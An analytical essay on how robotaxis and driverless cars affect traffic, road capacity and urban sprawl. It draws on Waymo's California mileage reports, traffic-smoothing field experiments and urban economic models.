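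The other reason is deadheading, or driving without a passenger. A common estimate is that about 40 percent of ride-hailing miles are empty. Erhardt and colleagues cite figures of 20 percent for San Francisco and about 50 percent for New York. The San Francisco figure probably leaves out the drive to the pickup, because cars disappeared from the data as soon as their drivers accepted a ride.

### Waymo's first 29 months in California

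Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began full-time commercial robotaxi service in San Francisco in August 2023. It must report its mileage to the California Public Utilities Commission every quarter. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, May 2026) analyses these reports up to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles.

The regulator divides mileage into driving with no ride assigned, driving to a pickup, and driving with a passenger. Only 53.6 percent of Waymo's miles had a passenger on board. The number of vehicle miles for each mile of passenger trip was therefore

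$$\frac{1}{0.536} \approx 1.87.$$

A four-mile ride put about seven and a half miles of driving on the road.

The average trip carried 1.4 passengers. If long and short trips carried similar numbers, the fleet moved about 0.75 people per vehicle mile (1.4 × 0.536). A commuter driving alone moves one, so on this measure Waymo's cars used the road less efficiently. Abdelhalim takes the 1.4 as a sign that passengers have little interest in sharing, but it may reflect how many friends and relatives travel together more than whether strangers would accept a pooled ride.

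Waymo became more efficient as it grew. Its cars carried a passenger for only 36 percent of their miles in the first month, and that share rose before levelling off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8 by the end of 2025. The average wait between passengers was about 18 minutes in the final months, compared with 28.6 over the whole period. But trips became longer as the service spread into suburbs and onto freeways, and empty driving per trip stopped falling.

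### Why empty miles rose in 2026

The California Public Utilities Commission posts the companies' reports on its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, and Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis, compiles them by month. The first four rows of the table are sums of Platform Aeronaut's monthly figures. The last row comes from *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), and the split between the two kinds of empty driving is calculated from the growth rates Hubbard gives.

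| Quarter | Trips | Total miles | No ride assigned | Driving to a pickup | Passenger on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.2 million | 1.3 million | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Early 2025 | 1.8 million | 11.2 million | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| Late 2025 | 3.7 million | 24.7 million | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| April to June 2026 | 4.2 million | 28.1 million | 26% | 15% | 59% |
| July to September 2026 | 4.1 million | 33.3 million | 33% | 15% | 52% |

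In the second quarter of 2026, 41.1 percent of Waymo's miles were empty, which was below the plateau Abdelhalim had found. The empty share rose to 47.9 percent in the third quarter, when Waymo drove 18 percent more miles than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Cars with no ride assigned accounted for about 70 percent of the additional miles.

Hubbard offers three possible explanations but says the data are not enough to choose between them. One is that Waymo, which stopped using freeways in the spring and resumed at the end of July, spread its cars less efficiently while the freeway network was only partly open. This effect looks minor in the monthly figures. In June, when Waymo's cars used no freeways, 41.9 percent of miles were empty, compared with 40.7 percent in April. For this explanation to matter, returning to freeways would have had to cause much more disruption than leaving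 them.

Waymo may also have been positioning cars for its expansion. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved service in more of Northern and Southern California on 14 August, halfway through the quarter. But in its pilot programme, the regulator counts only miles driven during passenger service, and in 2022 Waymo corrected three pilot reports that had wrongly included test driving. If the same rule applies to Waymo's paid service, miles driven only to prepare cars for new streets should not appear in the figures.

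The third explanation, that the fleet grew faster than demand, fits best. Weekly rides in July and August were about 9 percent below June's level, while Waymo kept adding cars. If this is right, the empty share should fall again as demand catches up with the fleet. September was already Waymo's busiest month in the state. But a company expanding quickly may have more cars than it needs for years.

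These figures cover only part of the industry. According to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, Tesla runs its California rides under the kind of permit that limousine companies use, so it does not have to file the same reports. The California ratios also may not hold in the much denser Chinese cities where other companies run robotaxis.

### The dispute over New York

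In July 2026 the advocacy group Open Plans and a transport research programme at Hunter College applied the California figures to New York, where robotaxis do not yet carry paying passengers. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo's cars drive 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, while New York's Ubers and Lyfts drive 1.49, so replacing them with Waymos would take 14.8 percent more driving for the same trips. Waymo's third-quarter figures, which came out later, raise its ratio to 1.92 and the increase in driving to 29 percent.

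Streetsblog NYC (2026), which shares a parent company with Open Plans, reported that 2,000 robotaxis in New York would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day, or about 147 miles per car, if they replaced no existing taxi trips. Open Plans also expects the cars to drive a larger share of their miles empty than in California, because kerb space is so scarce. It estimates that Waymo's cars in California spend 58 percent of their waiting time parked, and that each percentage point less would raise empty mileage by 1.5 percent. If they could park for only 25 percent of that time, they would drive about 50 percent more empty miles, and the ratio of total miles to miles with passengers would be about 2.1 instead of 1.71.

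Arielle Fleisher, who manages Waymo's policy research, answered for the company in *Waymo Speaks* (2026). She called the comparison a false equivalence because New York is much denser than California, and a car in a dense city does not have to go far for its next passenger.

Adding idle cars shortens the drive to a pickup, but with diminishing returns. If idle cars are scattered at random with a density of $d$ per square mile, the nearest one is on average $1/(2\sqrt{d})$ miles from a passenger in a straight line. Halving that distance takes four times as many idle cars, so going from four per square mile to sixteen cuts it from a quarter of a mile to an eighth. In California, the average drive to a pickup fell from 1.1 miles in early 2024 to 0.8 a year later, when Waymo was giving nearly eight times as many rides. It was back to 1.0 in the second quarter of 2026, probably because the service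 had spread into less dense areas.

But driving to a pickup makes up only about a third of Waymo's empty miles. Most of the rest is driving with no ride assigned, which density reduces only indirectly, by shortening the time until the next request. Open Plans' own numbers are better evidence for Fleisher. New York's Uber and Lyft drivers face the same shortage of parking, and a ratio of 1.49 means a third of their miles are empty, less than the 40 percent often quoted for ride-hailing in general. Waymo would probably do better in New York than in California if it could work the same streets as these drivers with a comparable number of passengers. Open Plans may still be right that Waymo would do worse than the drivers it replaced.

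Fleisher also argues that Waymo has a stronger reason than Uber to avoid empty miles, because it pays for energy and wear itself, while Uber leaves those costs to its drivers. A Waymo spokesman told Streetsblog NYC that the company's empty share was "decreasing over time", which was true when he said it. Waymo does have this incentive, but it does not pay for the delay its empty cars cause to everyone else. It also wins business by keeping idle cars near likely passengers, which shortens waits. Such a company will tolerate more empty driving than is best for the city.

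The spokesman also objected that Waymo had a little over 3,500 cars in the whole country, while New York alone had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicle drivers, so replacing them all was unrealistic. This difference in scale makes a large effect on New York's traffic unlikely in the next few years, though it has no bearing on how much traffic each robotaxi would add.

### Waiting at the kerb

A robotaxi without a passenger can park, go to a depot or keep driving. At Waymo's request, researchers at UC Berkeley, UC Irvine and Ajou University in South Korea simulated a ban on robotaxis waiting at the kerb in San Francisco. Autofleet, whose software they used, says the simulated fleet had 1,700 cars and served 68,000 trips a day. In the simulation, a complete ban increased the fleet's total travel by nearly 60 percent, or more than 200,000 kilometres a day. Fleisher cites the same study as finding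 that kerbside waiting cuts empty miles by more than 60 percent.

The similar percentages measure different things. If both compare a complete ban with no restrictions, they imply that the fleet would drive about 340,000 kilometres a day without restrictions, at most 40 percent of them empty, and about 540,000 under the ban, roughly 60 percent of them empty.

Robotaxis in San Francisco can already wait at the kerb if they follow the ordinary parking rules. Waymo's fleet was already parking for much of its waiting time in 2026, when it drove 41 to 48 percent of its miles empty. The study therefore does not show how to cut today's empty miles by 60 percent. Chris Kucera, a local transport advocate, made a similar objection in Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026), noting that Waymo had funded the study and that the ban does not exist.

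A ban is a more useful comparison for New York, where drivers may find no space to wait even if the law allows it. An article in Streetsblog NYC (2026) used the 60 percent figure to argue against letting robotaxis into the city, while Waymo uses it to argue for giving them space. The simulation is consistent with both positions, because it shows that a large fleet needs somewhere to stop. The city has to decide whether the service is worth the space.

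When the researchers barred robotaxis from parking in just two places, residential streets and metered spaces, empty travel rose by only 5.4 percent. A city could apparently keep idle robotaxis away from most homes without adding much traffic, at least if it has as much other kerb space as San Francisco.

Fleisher adds that shops could receive eight to ten times as many potential customer visits from a space used by robotaxis as from one used for private parking. Kucera doubts this, because a robotaxi waiting outside a shop may have dropped its last passenger several streets away. Kucera's argument is stronger, because the number of trips a car makes after leaving a space is a poor measure of how many customers it brought there.

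### Which trips robotaxis replace

Waymo's reports give the distance its cars drive, but the effect on traffic also depends on what the passengers would otherwise have done. The table uses Abdelhalim's ratio of 1.87 vehicle miles per passenger-trip mile and assumes that Uber and Lyft cars carry no passengers for 40 percent of their mileage.

| Without the robotaxi, the passenger would have | Driving removed per mile of trip | Net driving added |
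|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 1.67 miles | 0.20 miles |
| Driven their own car | 1.00 mile | 0.87 miles |
| Taken the bus, walked, cycled or stayed at home | none | 1.87 miles |

Suppose that half of all robotaxi trips belong in the last row, as surveys of Uber and Lyft passengers suggest, and a quarter in each of the others. Each mile a passenger travels then adds about 1.2 miles of traffic on average. Robotaxi passengers may differ from Uber and Lyft passengers, but on these assumptions the trips in every row add traffic, so a different mix would only change how much they add.

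If Waymo cut the share of miles it drives empty to 20 percent, it would drive 1.25 miles per mile of trip and remove traffic whenever it replaced an Uber. It would still add a quarter of a mile for each mile that someone would have driven in their own car. To do better than private cars, robotaxis would have to carry strangers together, as in the pooled Lisbon fleet. At Waymo's present ratio of total miles to trip miles, each ride would have to carry an average of almost two people who would otherwise have driven.

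Households could also sell a car and travel less. One more trip costs a car owner little more than the fuel, but a robotaxi passenger pays the full cost of every trip and so has a reason to walk to the shop or combine errands. Robotaxis would drive 1.87 miles for each mile a passenger rode, so someone who replaced a car with robotaxis would have to cut their car travel by about 46 percent before traffic fell. Some city residents might well do that. But ride-hailing also charges by the trip, and it had no visible effect on the number of cars per household in San Francisco.

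Waymo is still too small for its effect to show up in citywide traffic counts. In September 2025 it accounted for only a fraction of California's taxi trips, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. It could already affect traffic on particular streets, since ride-hailing did the most harm where pickups were concentrated. Measuring this would take a study like the one by Erhardt and colleagues, which would compare road speeds before and after robotaxis arrived and track where the cars were. Waymo treats the number of trips in each neighbourhood as confidential and omits it from its public reports, so outside researchers would have to collect the location data themselves.

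## Could driverless cars raise road capacity faster than they raise traffic?

Extra traffic causes delay only if the road can't carry it. Driverless cars might let existing roads carry more, because they could follow each other more closely, hold a steadier speed and crash less often. *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres, 2019) simulated a network of cars that coordinate with one another and reported "radically improved roadway capacity". If real roads improved that much, people could travel more and still arrive sooner.

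### The gap between cars

Headway is the time between the front of one car passing a point and the front of the next car passing it. The number of cars a lane carries in an hour is 3,600 divided by the average headway in seconds. On a busy motorway lane the average headway is roughly 1.8 seconds, which gives about 2,000 cars an hour. Halving the headway to 0.9 seconds would double that to 4,000.

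Part of a human driver's headway is time to react, and a computer needs less of it. Brakes impose a limit that automation does not remove. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give a rule for how fast a car can go and still stop in time if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. For two cars at the same speed $u$, it implies a gap of at least

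$$s_0 + \frac{u^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{a_L}\right),$$

where $s_0$ is a safety margin, $a$ is the hardest the following car can brake and $a_L$ is the same for the leader. Suppose that both cars travel at 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), the follower can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the leader at 8. With a 3-metre margin and cars 5 metres long, the headway comes to 0.9 seconds, so 4,000 cars an hour is about the limit on a dry road. If rain halves the braking of both cars, the headway rises to 1.5 seconds and the lane carries about 2,400. Neither figure allows any time to react.

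Capacity also grows slowly while people still drive many of the cars. The table assumes headways of 1.8 seconds for human drivers and 0.9 seconds for driverless cars. In the last column, a driverless car can keep the shorter headway only behind another driverless car that signals when it is braking.

| Driverless share of cars | Capacity, close behind any car | Capacity, close only behind another driverless car |
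|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5% | +0.5% |
| 25% | +14% | +3% |
| 50% | +33% | +14% |
| 75% | +60% | +39% |
| 100% | +100% | +100% |

The last column rises late because, when half of all cars are driverless and are mixed randomly with the rest, only a quarter of all cars are driverless cars following another driverless car.

### Why city streets would gain less

A traffic light that is green half the time halves what a lane can carry. Closer following would get more cars through each green phase, but pedestrians and crossing traffic still need their turn. A faster motorway also delivers cars sooner to the junctions at its exits. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2022 road test near Nashville used two routes, even with only 100 cars, because a single loop would probably have jammed an exit ramp and might have backed traffic up onto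 the motorway.

Cars could avoid some stops if they coordinated in advance which goes first. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports a trial at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, on a course with a merge, a slow zone and a roundabout. A car under this kind of control finished the course in 17 percent less time than the same car with a human driver. City junctions also have cyclists and pedestrians, who don't transmit their planned movements to cars.

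Robotaxis also have to stop for passengers. Erhardt and colleagues put the disruption from each stop on a major street at 145 seconds. At that rate, 25 stops an hour in one place would disrupt the kerb lane continuously, however closely the cars behind followed one another.

Driverless cars may take up more road than cars driven by people. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis in which highly automated cars tended to keep longer headways than human drivers and leave larger gaps in stopped traffic. If the average headway rose from 1.8 to 2.4 seconds, a lane would carry 1,500 cars an hour, a quarter fewer than before. Companies may shorten the gaps as they gain confidence, but those held responsible for every crash have good reason to leave a margin.

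Preventing crashes is a more dependable gain because it keeps lanes open even if the gaps between cars stay the same, but it doesn't help roads that jam every morning without a crash.

### Stop-and-go waves on a ring road

In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping travels backwards along the road. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, produced such waves by putting 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres round and telling the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened. Once a wave had formed, one car began driving at roughly the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped away and let it close when that car slowed, so the drivers behind had less reason to brake.

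| Who controlled the car's speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer, with a target speed set by the researchers | -81% | -42.5% | 1,827 to 2,085 (+14%) |
| A trained human driver | -50% | -22% | 1,828 to 2,008 (+10%) |
| A computer that estimated the average speed itself | -55% | -28% | 1,755 to 1,711 (-2.5%) |

One car in about 21 smoothed traffic around the whole ring, and a human driver could do it almost as well as a computer. The evidence that this raised capacity is much weaker. The table compares the first period that had waves to the best period under control. In the run with the 14 percent gain, flow peaked at 2,133 cars an hour after the researchers had switched the controller off and the wave had returned. In the second run, too, flow ended higher than it was when the waves began. Perhaps the drivers went faster as they got used to the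 track.

The ring also had no junctions or lane changes, and its traffic never exceeded 30 miles an hour. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real motorway.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

Several of the ring-road researchers helped found the CIRCLES consortium, which ran the Nashville test on Interstate 24 in November 2022. Of the 100 cars in the test, 97 were Nissan Rogues with an added computer that adjusted the factory cruise control by simulating button presses on the steering wheel. A server suggested speeds based on live traffic data, and 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle along four miles of road.

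According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page, the test demonstrated that automating about 5 percent of traffic can smooth the waves and save fuel for everyone. Lee and colleagues' published results are more tentative. Waves persisted on both days they analysed. Drivers had the controllers on 38 percent of the time on the first day and 78 percent on the second. In one case, a wave shrank as two controlled cars passed through it, grew as four cars with their controllers off went through, and shrank again when more controlled cars arrived. Lee and colleagues describe this as an anecdote and report no gain in capacity.

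The clearest measurement comes from a single car that ran a different controller. Hayat and colleagues found that the variance of speeds in the 1.4 kilometres behind the car was half that in the traffic ahead, so the typical swing in speed was about 30 percent smaller. The waves began to reappear about 600 metres behind the car. If congested cars are 20 metres apart, smoothing a whole lane would therefore take about one controlled car in 30. That share is encouragingly small, but the estimate comes from one car on one morning, and the traffic ahead may have differed from the traffic behind for other reasons.

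Ji and colleagues later used the same cameras to estimate what smoothing could achieve at best. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from nine weeks of morning traffic in 2024 and calculated a smoother version of each. Cars would have emitted 10 to 14 percent less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and heavy trucks 26 to 32 percent less. The fuel savings are worthwhile, but the method could not measure any gain in speed because it kept each trip's duration the same.

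The calculation also lets each car fall up to a tenth of a mile (about 160 metres) behind its real position. In earlier field trials, other drivers moved into such gaps or tailgated the car that left them. Smoothing therefore conflicts with close following, at least until most cars are driverless. With a limit of 32 metres, smoothing still cut emissions by 6 to 11 percent. It helped least on the worst day, when an incident had closed several lanes and the possible saving was 2.5 percent.

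### Cruise control already on sale

Some automation makes the waves worse. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested it on seven 2018 models over more than 1,200 miles. A system is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes down a line of cars, and none of the seven models met that standard. When seven identical cars followed a leader that slowed by 6 miles an hour, the last car slowed by 25, and its cruise control then switched itself off. On average, each car made the slowdown about 23 percent larger.

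Adaptive cruise control systems do not amplify every disturbance. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, modelled a 2015 electric car whose cruise control was also unstable and found that a moderately long line of such cars could still damp some disturbances. Geffen and colleagues analysed about 40 hours of European tests and found that, under cruise control, electric cars held steadier speeds and shorter gaps than combustion cars. The tests took place on closed tracks and quiet roads, and the comparison did not include human drivers, so this is only weak evidence that newer cars might do better in heavy traffic.

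Partial automation can also reduce road capacity when drivers take back control. In the model in *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025), one driver's intervention can set off others, which lowers the flow by up to about 100 cars an hour in each lane. Fully driverless cars would avoid this, and engineers could program them to damp traffic waves. But Lee and colleagues observe that manufacturers mostly design cruise control for safety and comfort. Buyers pay for those qualities, while smoother traffic largely benefits the drivers behind them.

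### How much capacity would be enough

Suppose that every car is driverless. Let $v$ be the cost to the traveller of a minute in the car, relative to today, so that $v = 0.7$ means a minute costs 30 percent less. Let $T$ be travel time, $V$ traffic and $C$ capacity, also relative to today. The time cost of a trip is then $vT$, and if traffic responds to it with elasticity $e$,

$$V = (vT)^{-e}.$$

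If trips take as long as they do now, $T = 1$ and traffic is $(1/v)^e$. The road can carry this traffic at today's speed only if its capacity has grown by the same factor. Congestion therefore gets worse whenever

$$\left(\frac{1}{v}\right)^e > C.$$

With $v = 0.7$ and $e = 1$, the left side is 1.43, so capacity must grow by 43 percent to keep speeds from falling. The average headway would have to fall from 1.8 seconds to 1.26. The shortest cruise-control setting on the Nashville cars leaves a gap of about 1.2 seconds. Including the length of the car, that is a headway of nearly 1.4 seconds at motorway speed, which is still too long.

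The capacity needed depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.4, the estimate of Taiebat and colleagues, the same fall in time cost requires only 15 percent more capacity. An elasticity of one is more plausible over decades. If the cost of a minute of travel halved, capacity would have to grow by 32 percent at an elasticity of 0.4 and double at an elasticity of one.

Empty cars further increase the road capacity needed, because they add traffic without adding passenger trips. In the Sacramento experiment, empty trips multiplied household mileage by about 1.2. That would raise the required capacity increase from 15 percent to 39 percent, and the 43 percent figure to 72 percent. Waymo's fleet drove 1.87 vehicle miles for each mile of passenger trip. At that ratio, capacity would have to more than double even with an elasticity of 0.4.

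Traffic could also grow before capacity does. If a quarter of drivers switch to driverless cars, again with $v = 0.7$ and $e = 1$, and these cars follow closely only behind one another, then at today's speeds traffic would rise by 11 percent and capacity by 5 percent. The two increases are equal when about half of drivers have switched, and beyond that point capacity rises more than traffic. A motorway might therefore get slower for years before it got faster, and a city street limited by its traffic lights and pickups might never get faster. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, describe earlier research along similar lines, in which gains are modest at low adoption and larger later, but extra travel and empty driving can then erode them.

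### Slower trips that cost the passenger less

Passengers in driverless cars can be better off even if the traffic is worse. On a badly overloaded road, where travel time grows with the fourth power of traffic relative to capacity, $T = (V/C)^4$. Combining this with the equation for traffic, and keeping $e = 1$, gives

$$T = \left(\frac{1}{vC}\right)^{4/5}.$$

The table shows the results for $v = 0.7$.

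| Capacity | Traffic | Travel time | Time cost to a driverless-car passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| -10% | -1% | +45% | +1% |
| No change | +7% | +33% | -7% |
| +20% | +24% | +15% | -20% |
| +43% | +43% | No change | -30% |
| +100% | +87% | -24% | -47% |

With 20 percent more capacity, a 30-minute trip takes 34.5 minutes, but the passenger finds it only as burdensome as 24 minutes of travel today. If the fare or running cost stays the same, her generalised cost falls, and she has no reason to go back to driving herself. She would gain nothing only if cautious driving cut capacity by about 9 percent or more.

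Added delay is a full loss to anyone who finds travel time as burdensome as before, including people who still drive themselves during the transition. These drivers might also end up on slower routes. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated a small Hungarian town in which driverless cars replaced a third of the drivers and learned which streets to take. The driverless cars cut their travel times by up to 5 percent. The effect on human drivers varied with the goal the researchers gave the cars, but whenever that goal included a car's own travel time, the driverless cars had shorter travel times than the humans.

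Bus passengers could already read or sleep on the way, so automation doesn't compensate them for a slower road. With 20 percent more capacity, a 30-minute bus ride in the same traffic also takes 34.5 minutes, and the burden of the travel time rises by the same 15 percent. Buses also come less often. Twelve buses sharing a one-hour circuit arrive every five minutes, but if the circuit takes 69 minutes, they arrive every five minutes and 45 seconds unless the company pays for more buses and drivers.

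## Would driverless cars spread cities out?

Passengers who don't mind a slow trip may not mind a long one either, so they could live farther from work, where land is cheaper, as people did when trams and later cars made travel faster. Most models predict that driverless cars would spread cities out again, but their estimates vary widely, and some predict a more compact city. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about where the cars would be during the working day.

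### The city with one centre

The standard model, which Alonso, Mills and Muth developed in the 1960s, puts every job in the centre of a city and surrounds it with identical households. A household that lives farther out spends more on commuting, so it accepts the location only if the land is cheaper. In equilibrium nobody gains by moving, because the rent a household saves by living one mile farther out equals the cost of commuting the extra mile. The city ends where households would pay no more for land than farmers would.

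Suppose the edge is 10 miles from the centre and every household rents a quarter-acre lot, which a farmer would rent for $125 a year. Living one mile farther out adds two miles of driving a day, or about 500 a year. If each mile driven costs 80 cents (30 to run the car and 50 for the driver's time), living a mile farther out costs the household $400 a year. A lot at the edge therefore rents for $125 a year and one beside the centre for $4,125.

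If driverless cars cut the time cost to 20 cents, living a mile further out costs $250 a year, and the rent beside the centre falls to $2,625. Every household is $1,500 a year better off. Households at the edge gain entirely from cheaper commuting, while those beside the centre gain from lower rent, at their landlords' expense.

With the same number of households, the city's edge moves outward only if the average lot gets bigger. People take bigger lots when land is cheaper and they have more money left over. If the average lot grew by a fifth, the city would need a fifth more land, and its edge would move from 10 miles to about 11. So the amount of sprawl depends on how much land people want as well as on the cost of travel.

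### Where the car spends the day

*Self-Driving Cars and the City* (Larson and Zhao, 2017) cites estimates that parking takes up 20 to 40 percent of the land in American city centres. A driverless car can drop its owner at work and leave, so offices or homes could replace the car parks. That would let more people work and live near the centre.

But if the car drives home after dropping off its passenger and comes back in the evening, each mile between home and work adds four miles of driving a day, two of them empty. In the example above, this doubles the running cost per mile of commute from 30 cents to 60. Adding 20 cents for the passenger's time brings the total back to 80 cents, so living farther out costs as much as it did before.

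*Self-driving cars will change cities* (Zakharenko, 2016) uses a model fitted to a typical American city. It assumes that driverless cars halve the cost of time spent commuting and that owners can park them wherever is cheapest. Once driverless cars cost no more to own than ordinary cars, nearly all of them park during the day in a belt just outside the business district. Firms use the land freed from parking, and rents rise by 34 percent at the very centre but fall by around 40 percent farther out. The average commute gets 14 percent longer, partly because more people commute at all, but the city's radius grows by only 3.5 percent.

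The modelled city grows so little because Zakharenko assumes that households consume land and other goods in fixed proportions. They therefore don't choose bigger gardens just because land is cheap, and use more land only as they become richer.

In a paper for the American Economic Association's 2018 meeting, Larson and Zhao model a city where households take more land when it gets cheaper. The city has 450,000 households and is based on Charlotte, Indianapolis, Kansas City and San Antonio. They assume that driverless cars reduce the cost of an hour's commuting from half the hourly wage to a fifth. The table compares each scenario with a city of ordinary petrol cars.

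| Cars | Daytime location | Use of old central parking land | City area | Land price beside the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless, petrol | Centre | Still parking | +33% | -44% |
| Driverless, petrol | Home | Housing | -12% | +16% |
| Driverless, petrol | Home | Offices | -8% | +14% |
| Ordinary, electric | Centre | Still parking | +13% | -18% |
| Driverless, electric | Home | Offices | +12% | -20% |
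| Driverless, electric, shared | Carrying other passengers, or parked outside the city | Offices | +45% | -43% |

The city shrinks in two of these scenarios mainly because cars drive home empty, which makes long commutes expensive. The freed land explains little of the change, since central parking covers only 0.8 of the model city's 273 square miles and the city loses between 22 and 34. Electric cars make the empty trip cheaper, and the city no longer shrinks. Electric cars alone expand the city by 13 percent, and making them driverless hardly changes this.

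Probably not everyone would send the car home. Fuel and wear in the model cost roughly 36 cents a mile. Over 250 working days, the empty round trip would cost more than the model's $1,200 yearly parking fee for anyone living more than about seven miles out. Those households would do better to keep paying for a space, or to use a belt of parking like Zakharenko's. The length of the empty trip would then not depend on where they lived, so it would not discourage them from moving farther out. Larson and Zhao acknowledge that their scenarios are extremes and that the outcome probably lies between them.

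Larson and Zhao describe Zakharenko's city as shrinking, though its area grows by 7 percent. The two models agree more than that description suggests, since both predict expansion unless cars make long empty trips at high cost. The size of the expansion is much less certain, because Larson and Zhao's starting city is 42 percent smaller than the average of the four real cities, an error about as large as the biggest effect in the table.

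Household energy use rises by 2 to 6 percent in all five driverless scenarios in the table. Even when commuting takes less energy, as in the last two, people spend their savings on bigger homes and other goods that need energy to make or run. The published version, Zhao and Larson (2020), *Self-driving cars and the city*, also finds sprawl in some models, greater density in others and higher energy use in all of them. It finds that housing becomes more affordable in most.

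### Cruising instead of parking

A driverless car could also stay in the centre and keep moving. In *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, Millard-Ball (2019) points out that cruising costs less at lower speeds because the car covers fewer miles in an hour. At 30 cents a mile, eight hours of driving cost $48 at 20 miles an hour but less than $5 at 2 miles an hour, which is less than a day's parking in many city centres. Cars that are only waiting therefore cost less to run if they slow each other down, and Millard-Ball used game theory to show that they could do so without communicating.

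Millard-Ball's simulation of downtown San Francisco suggests that driverless cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres. Part of the increase comes from new trips by people who now avoid driving downtown because of the cost of parking, which effectively falls by 90 percent. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, as few as 2,000 driverless cars could slow traffic in downtown San Francisco to less than 2 miles an hour.

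Gridlock on this scale seems unlikely to last, since it would also trap the cars' owners on their way to and from work, and a city could ban cruising. The more general point about parking is stronger, because parking fees are one of the main things that keep cars out of city centres, and a car that can drive itself away makes them easy to avoid. In the Sacramento chauffeur experiment, several downtown commuters avoided parking fees by sending the car home.

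Unlike sending the car home, cruising costs the same wherever the owner lives, so it gives nobody a reason to live closer in. It also clogs central streets, which could lead employers to move out. Cars that leave for a parking belt do less harm because, as Zakharenko notes, they travel against the main flow in both the morning and the evening.

### An estimate for Boston

The economists Imke Reimers and Benjamin Shiller estimated the effect in Massachusetts in *Will New Driving Technologies Change the Value of Public Transportation Investments?* (2025). The state requires towns near public transport to allow more housing, and there have been proposals to spend up to $55 billion on the network, about $8,000 per resident. Shiller wondered whether this would still make sense if people stopped wanting to take the train. He explained the work in *Forty Per Cent More Driving*, an interview by Andrew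 Miller (2026).

Nobody can yet observe a region full of private driverless cars, so Reimers and Shiller inferred demand from the choices that Boston commuters make now. They estimated how much people dislike a minute of driving, a minute on a train, a change of trains and a higher price. They then added driverless cars to the model as a new option, assuming that a minute in one is only as unpleasant as a minute on the train.

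The model includes congestion. Reimers and Shiller estimated how traffic affects travel times in a series of rings around Boston and assumed that driverless cars would take up as much road as ordinary ones. As more people drive, trips slow down and some commuters change their minds. The results describe the point at which travel times and commuters' choices are consistent with each other.

Commuting mileage rose by 30 to 40 percent, depending on the version of the model, because people drove somewhat more and lived farther from their work. The figure excludes midday trips and deliveries, and Shiller expects deliveries to grow as driverless trucks make shipping cheaper. Public transport use and revenue fell by a little over 10 percent, but small improvements in speed recovered all of the lost revenue.

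This is a much larger increase in commuting than in the one-centre models. In Zakharenko's city the average commute grew by 14 percent, and in Larson and Zhao's city with downtown parking, fuel use for commuting rose by 11 percent. One likely reason is that a real region has jobs in many places, so people can live in one suburb and work in a distant one. Their commutes can lengthen without any new building at the edge, which makes miles driven a poor measure of how far a city has spread.

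### Would so few people leave the train?

A loss of about a tenth looks small, because a private driverless car offers the comfort of a train seat without the walk to the station, the wait or the change of trains, and so ought to attract many more passengers. The rise of a third in driving also needs explaining if so few people switch to it.

The two results in the second puzzle are compatible if people change homes or jobs, as Shiller says they do. If 75 of every 100 commuters drive, 15 take public transport, and a tenth of those 15 switch to driving, the number of drivers rises by only 2 percent. For total mileage to rise by 30 percent, the average drive then has to get about 27 percent longer. That would be very hard to explain if everyone kept the same home and job.

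Shiller attributes the small loss to congestion. Each minute in the car becomes less unpleasant, but the trip takes longer, while a train on its own track is as fast as before. In one respect this reverses the Downs-Thomson paradox, because slower roads keep the railway from losing more passengers.

Several of the model's assumptions probably make its estimate of the loss too low, though. Shiller now thinks time in one's own driverless car would be more pleasant than time on a train, because people could hold private conversations or even shave. If driverless cars increased road capacity, congestion would also keep fewer people on trains. And Miller says owners in the model use their cars much as they do today. If the cars could leave the centre to avoid parking fees, driving to a downtown job would become much cheaper, and those are the trips on which trains have their greatest advantage.

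The model also treats public transport as a single category, and Shiller says he was mainly thinking of commuter rail and the subway. Buses would sit in the same traffic as the extra cars. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles Will Clog City Centres unless Lawmakers Step Up* (2018) describes an earlier Boston study, which predicted that driverless taxis would draw short trips away from public transport and make downtown trips 5.5 percent slower. A 10 percent loss is plausible for a fast railway into a crowded centre, but a bus route could lose far more.

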